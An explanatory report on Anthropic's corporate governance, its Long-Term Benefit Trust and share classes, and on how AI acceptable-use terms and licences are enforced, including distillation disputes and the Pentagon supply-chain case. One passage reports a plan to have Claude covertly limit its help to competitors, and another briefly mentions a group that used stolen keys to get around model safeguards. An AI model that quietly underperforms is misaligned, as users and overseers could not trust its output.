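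Anthropic gave the power to choose directors to a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in most companies, stockholders elect and can remove the directors, who are often paid in stock themselves. The trust's members own no stock in the company, but the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T. These shares let it elect "a gradually increasing number" of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

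When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust chose its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and a year later it chose Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

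The trust appointees' majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on May 22. His seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted three trust appointees among the six remaining directors. Under the company's charter at the time, chief executive Dario Amodei could usually break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the trust had given up a power that takes almost no effort to use.

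It is uncertain how many directors the trust has appointed. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February 2026, and loops inferred that the trust had. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, at first thought so too, but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a trust appointee.

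Some of the slowness was deliberate, because the trust's power grew in stages. The trustees may also have seen little reason to hurry because they were satisfied with the existing directors and expected to agree with management, or they may have had trouble finding qualified people without conflicts of interest. But if the trust had wanted to stop a launch in the summer of 2026, its three directors could not have outvoted the other three.

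The trustees' backgrounds may matter as much as their votes. By the fall of 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trustees might understand foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. The trust looks to Mowshowitz like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

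Independence from management is another concern, because a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid antagonizing it, even without owning any of its stock. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become an Anthropic executive, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions.

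### New powers of review

On April 29, 2026, fifteen days after the trust's appointees gained their majority, Anthropic gave the trust new powers in its scaling policy. The trust can request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic must get the trust's approval for the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, tests of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards.

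The trust can also declare a report "significantly redacted" on its own judgment. If the report covers a model that meets the research threshold, this declaration would trigger the mandatory outside review. The company's staff might therefore explain more in the first draft to avoid a review, much as a takeover bidder negotiates to avoid triggering a poison pill.

These powers do not let the trustees stop a model. They also depend on a policy that the board can amend without the trust's consent, as long as it consults the trust first. The trust could protect these powers by choosing directors who would refuse to weaken them, which is another reason the empty seat mattered.

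loops reports that the charter also requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. The trust cannot veto these actions, but its directors can try to block them. Executives planning such a deal would have a reason to find out what the trustees thought before signing.

### Who can outvote the trust

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 divided control among several groups. Anthropic described the following arrangement in its October prospectus:

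| Shareholders | What they can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| A company owned by the seven founders (Class F) | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None from this share |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | A few matters, including one contested director | None from these shares |
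| Public investors and others (Class A) | The remaining 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes but own roughly 10 percent of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that another holding of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, which implies the 10 percent figure. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The founders lose the special share once their voting company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

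These terms protect the mission well against outside investors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. A fund that wanted faster growth therefore could not take over the board by buying shares. The trust's power does not expire. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their financial reason to put profit first, though they may still want to beat competitors.

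The protection is meant to outlast the founders. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, explains that once the founders' special share lapses, Anthropic will have a staggered board like those that made poison pills so effective. Even if someone not committed to the mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

The trust is weaker against the people who already run Anthropic. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives it no authority over strategy or daily management, so it has to work through directors and advice. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. On a seven-person board where the trust chooses four directors, it would lose its majority if it lost one contested seat. KSL adds that the company used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the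 committee that oversees board nominations.

The employee vote gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. It could prevent a similar crisis, because trustees who wanted to replace a founder would first have to consider whether employees would support them, though this may also make them less likely to try. Employees paid in equity could side with whoever promises the higher share price, as *Amoral Drift* would predict, but many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety and might side with the trust.

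Investors may have another way to remove the trust. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch", which Anthropic calls a failsafe, that lets a supermajority of stockholders dismiss it. Fried and Reiter think this reduces the risk of another Ben & Jerry's but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. If the switch counts votes as they are counted for general shareholder matters, public investors, who have at most 49.9 percent of the votes, can no longer use it without the founders. The founders' votes would then protect the trust from investors but make it more dependent on the founders.

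Before the offering, outsiders could not check how the switch counted votes, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust and inferred that the mechanism must be in that agreement. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that a company with strong terms would have little reason to hide them. The suspicion is fair, though lawyers often keep agreements private out of habit. Secrecy also makes the trust less able to influence employees and investors before it uses its powers, because they can't adjust to a power whose limits they don't know.

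### Evidence of influence without use

The best evidence would be a dated record of a plan that managers changed because they expected directors or trustees to object. Drafts of a risk report from before and after a briefing could show this, as could emails about a launch that never reached the board. Former executives could say which proposals they had dropped. Interviews with trustees alone would be weaker, because trustees may not know what managers decided not to propose and have a reason to think their own advice mattered.

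Some of this evidence is public for the AGI clause, because Microsoft openly negotiated over it, but almost none is public for OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. The best public hint about the trust is that it gained its review powers two weeks after its appointees became a majority of the board. New directors may have asked for the change, but Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its scaling policy propose such amendments, and they may have planned this one months earlier.

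The trustees could make their influence easier to see. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, according to Kahn, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from them. In these commentaries, they could report how often they have requested a review or persuaded managers to change a decision, without revealing anything that would help a competitor. They could also say whether they pressed for the training delay in November.

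A court may be the first to learn whether OpenAI changed any tests or releases to satisfy its safety committee. Sutskever's account of waiting for the right board became public because Musk sued the company. If the California attorney general's lawsuit reaches the exchange of documents, the state can ask for the committee's records to find out whether it influenced those decisions.

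## Acceptable-use terms and model licences

A provider's acceptable-use terms bind everyone who uses its model, but very few users read them. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 tools they examined. They cite an earlier study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. Most of the tools' providers can also change their terms whenever they like.

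### Account bans and lawsuits

If a model runs on the provider's computers, the provider can enforce its terms without going to court. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that people accept by using Claude, and they include the company's acceptable-use policy. Anthropic monitors use and may warn suspected violators, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts.

A provider that releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives up this control. It can't see what people do with their copies or switch those copies off. If someone breaks the licence, its main remedy is a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) recounts that Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

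California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a license term obliging licensees to preserve a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the license within 96 hours, but a downloaded copy will keep working after the license is revoked.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

Henderson and Lemley think that many of these terms would fail in court. A license permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, but they argue that developers own no copyright in their models' outputs, because copyright protects human authorship, and probably none in the weights either. If so, anyone can copy the outputs and weights without the developer's permission, and the developer can't enforce its terms by threatening to withdraw that permission.

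A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million ChatGPT answers online and someone who never agreed to OpenAI's terms trains a rival model on those answers, that person has not breached a contract with OpenAI.

Even a claim against the customer could fail, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim on this ground by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics in breach of the site's terms but did not own the lyrics. The federal appeals court in Chicago has been more willing to enforce such contracts, so a term's validity could depend on the state.

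This argument is weaker against terms on harmful use, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy, which copyright law does not cover, so a court might well enforce it against a customer who had clicked to accept it. Such terms can also cover conduct that American legislatures cannot ban, such as some hate speech. And a company may obey a term that may be unenforceable to avoid an expensive lawsuit, as tenants and workers often do with void terms in their contracts.

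As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms. Microsoft came close in December 2024, when it sued a group that had used stolen access keys to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's models. But it relied mainly on laws against hacking and racketeering, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a paying customer who broke the terms.

AI companies also have a reason not to test their terms in court. They train their models on websites whose own terms often forbid it. If a court ruled such terms binding, a developer could lose training data worth more than what it gained from the customer it sued.

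### Which terms companies enforce

Anthropic's transparency page reported more than a million account bans in the second half of 2025. The company's acceptable-use policy as a whole is therefore not dormant, even if many of its terms are.

Outsiders can't work out the chance of enforcement from the number of bans, because nobody knows how many breaches there are. A provider that bans 1,000 spammers a month catches half of them if there are 2,000 and 1 percent if there are 100,000. Some bans may also have little to do with harmful use, since one person can open many accounts and providers close accounts for other reasons.

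Companies publish more detail about their most serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. The report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected, so it can't show how much the company missed. OpenAI publishes similar reports, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024.

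These reports are more useful for telling which terms a company polices:

| Term | How the provider might notice a breach | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual images of children | Automated screening | A ban and a report to the authorities |
| No propaganda networks or cyberattacks | Investigators look for suspicious activity and linked accounts | Bans, and sometimes a published case study |
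| No training of rival models | Many accounts send large numbers of similar questions | Bans and public accusations |
| No tailored medical or legal advice without expert review | It seldom does, because the questions look ordinary | The model answers |
| No military use of downloaded weights | Someone publishes or leaks evidence | A public objection |

The law partly explains the first row. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. At the other extreme, Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the providers' terms restricted such uses.

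Enforcement also changes the terms, because a company learns where their wording fails only by applying them. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had caught state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The policy already banned this, but the rules were scattered across several sections, so Anthropic combined them into one.

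A ban deters people only if losing the account would hurt them. Suppose a fraudster earns $500 from each account before losing it and pays $20 for a replacement. Even if the provider catches him every time, the bans cost him only 4 percent of what he earns. A company that has built its product on the same model could lose its whole business, so it may obey even terms that the provider hardly ever enforces.

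### Researchers who fear a ban

Researchers who test whether models are safe are among those with most to lose. They may have to ask a model to help with a crime to find out whether it will, and that request can look exactly like misuse. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could reproduce frames from films. Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Henderson and Lemley report that the company removed this threat after researchers complained of its chilling effect.

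Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It also waives any terms of use that would forbid their work. Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, lets them appeal a suspension, and restores any account it penalized for good-faith research. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

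The letter is good evidence that many researchers were worried, but it does not measure how much research they abandoned. Much research still went ahead, since Henderson and Lemley found too many published studies of ways around models' safeguards to count. The abandoned studies may be the ones that would have embarrassed companies most. Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results the companies disliked, accusing them of breaking the terms by copying the companies' models.

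The technical safe harbor probably matters more, because companies routinely suspend accounts but seldom sue researchers. The legal danger has also shrunk. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not violate the federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2024, the US Copyright Office concluded that getting around a model's safeguards does not break the law against bypassing copyright protections. But the technical safe harbor would require more work from companies, which would have to distinguish real researchers from attackers posing as them.

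Companies have adopted these ideas only in part. In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt. Anthropic lets some cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards. This helps those it approves, but a researcher who wants to embarrass the company may be reluctant to ask for its permission.

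### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's license for Llama bars military use, warfare and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot from an early Llama model. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized. It could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights and an American court probably could not have enforced the license against them.

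The license therefore failed to stop at least one group that Meta would have wanted to stop. The report doesn't establish that the ban had no effect, since other Chinese researchers may have avoided Llama because of it. But they had good Chinese models to choose from, so a military lab that avoided Llama may not have considered the license.

The ban seems to have influenced Americans more. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Defense contractors have reputations to protect and lawyers who read licenses, so they had reason to wait for an exception. Meta may also have timed the announcement to answer its critics. Even so, a license without practical enforcement will probably restrain law-abiding companies more than foreign armies, which is the opposite of what most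 people would want from a ban on military use.

### Training on a rival's answers

Most major providers forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. This practice, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Henderson and Lemley consider these terms the least likely to survive in court, because they restrict competition and the copying of text that nobody owns. They also accuse the companies of hypocrisy for defending their own training on other people's writing as fair use.

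The terms did not stop everyone. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, or training on its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these companies had no legitimate accounts to lose. Anthropic's September 2026 report also has a section on distillation, the only kind of misuse in the report that involved one of the company's most powerful models.

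In August 2025, Anthropic also enforced its term against a company it could easily identify, cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude in ways that helped them build a competing product. OpenAI replied that comparing rivals' models was standard practice in the industry. OpenAI lost a useful tool but could carry on with its own models.

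The term may have more influence on individuals. Henderson and Lemley cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied. They also note that many machine learning researchers call such training "stealing", although the law may well allow it. For these researchers, the term seems to work as a norm, much as Cooter and Sunstein would predict. It also gives companies grounds to complain to officials. A member of the Federal Trade Commission said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on OpenAI's outputs in violation of its policies.

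Anthropic has supplemented the term with limits on the model itself. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company planned to covertly limit how well Claude Fable 5 could help competitors develop AI models. After researchers objected, Anthropic made the limits visible.

Hidden limits make sense against a determined rival, who can't get around a safeguard without knowing it exists. But they deter nobody until people find out about them. After that, even a researcher doing permitted work has to wonder whether a bad answer is a mistake or a penalty. Visible limits are easier to evade, but honest users can tell whether the limits apply to them.

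### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's best-known use restrictions ended up hurting the company. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused two days later.

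On March 3, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the restrictions had not affected any government mission. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If both were right, the restrictions had never been triggered and had not changed anyone's conduct.

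The Pentagon had other reasons to fight the terms. A commander in an emergency might not want to argue with a supplier about what counts as autonomous, and other suppliers might have asked for similar terms. The department was also concerned that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved, and a court later accepted that this was a risk. This concern would be much weaker if the department had a copy of the weights that Anthropic couldn't change. So the control that lets a provider enforce its terms on a hosted model can also make a customer distrust the provider.

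Anthropic's direct loss was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but the company told a court in March that the designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars because other customers might leave. Lawyers at Blank Rome later suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that drops Claude even for civilian work as a precaution is going further than the order requires.

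Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

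On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the government's favor (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

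Anthropic's refusal gave its other customers reason to believe that it would stand by its terms even if the consequences were severe. But the designation also showed other AI companies the risk of writing such terms. Within a day or so of the refusal, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that allowed all lawful uses, though it said the agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If other suppliers now leave restrictions out of their contracts, nobody will be able to count the ones they would otherwise have included.

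### A ban on cruelty to models

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's policy has also barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The company says the rule is only for extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. The research exemption makes this one of the few AI terms designed from the start to prevent a chilling effect.

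Anthropic expects to enforce the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026) points out that the policy also allows the company to suspend an account over any suspected violation, but it is unclear whether cruelty alone would lead to a suspension. Someone who loses only a conversation can start another, so the penalty is close to zero for a person determined to be cruel.

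The rule could still be useful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects it to Anthropic's study of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The company doesn't know whether they do. The rule forbids only behavior with no apparent purpose, so it restricts users very little even if Claude can't suffer. If Claude can, even a small reduction in cruelty may be worthwhile. The rule also gives users an explanation when Claude ends a conversation and may lead some people to see cruelty to a chatbot as something decent people don't do.

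Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious. If he is right, the rule protects nobody and may encourage users to believe that AI systems are conscious. The rule could also make Anthropic look caring without changing how users behave.

Anthropic is unusually well placed to find out whether its rule against cruelty to Claude changes behavior, because it introduced the penalty long before the rule. Some Claude models gained the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, so the company could compare how often they ended them before and after November 12. Publicity about the rule would complicate the comparison, since some people would test Claude out of curiosity. As of October, Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends a conversation (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*).
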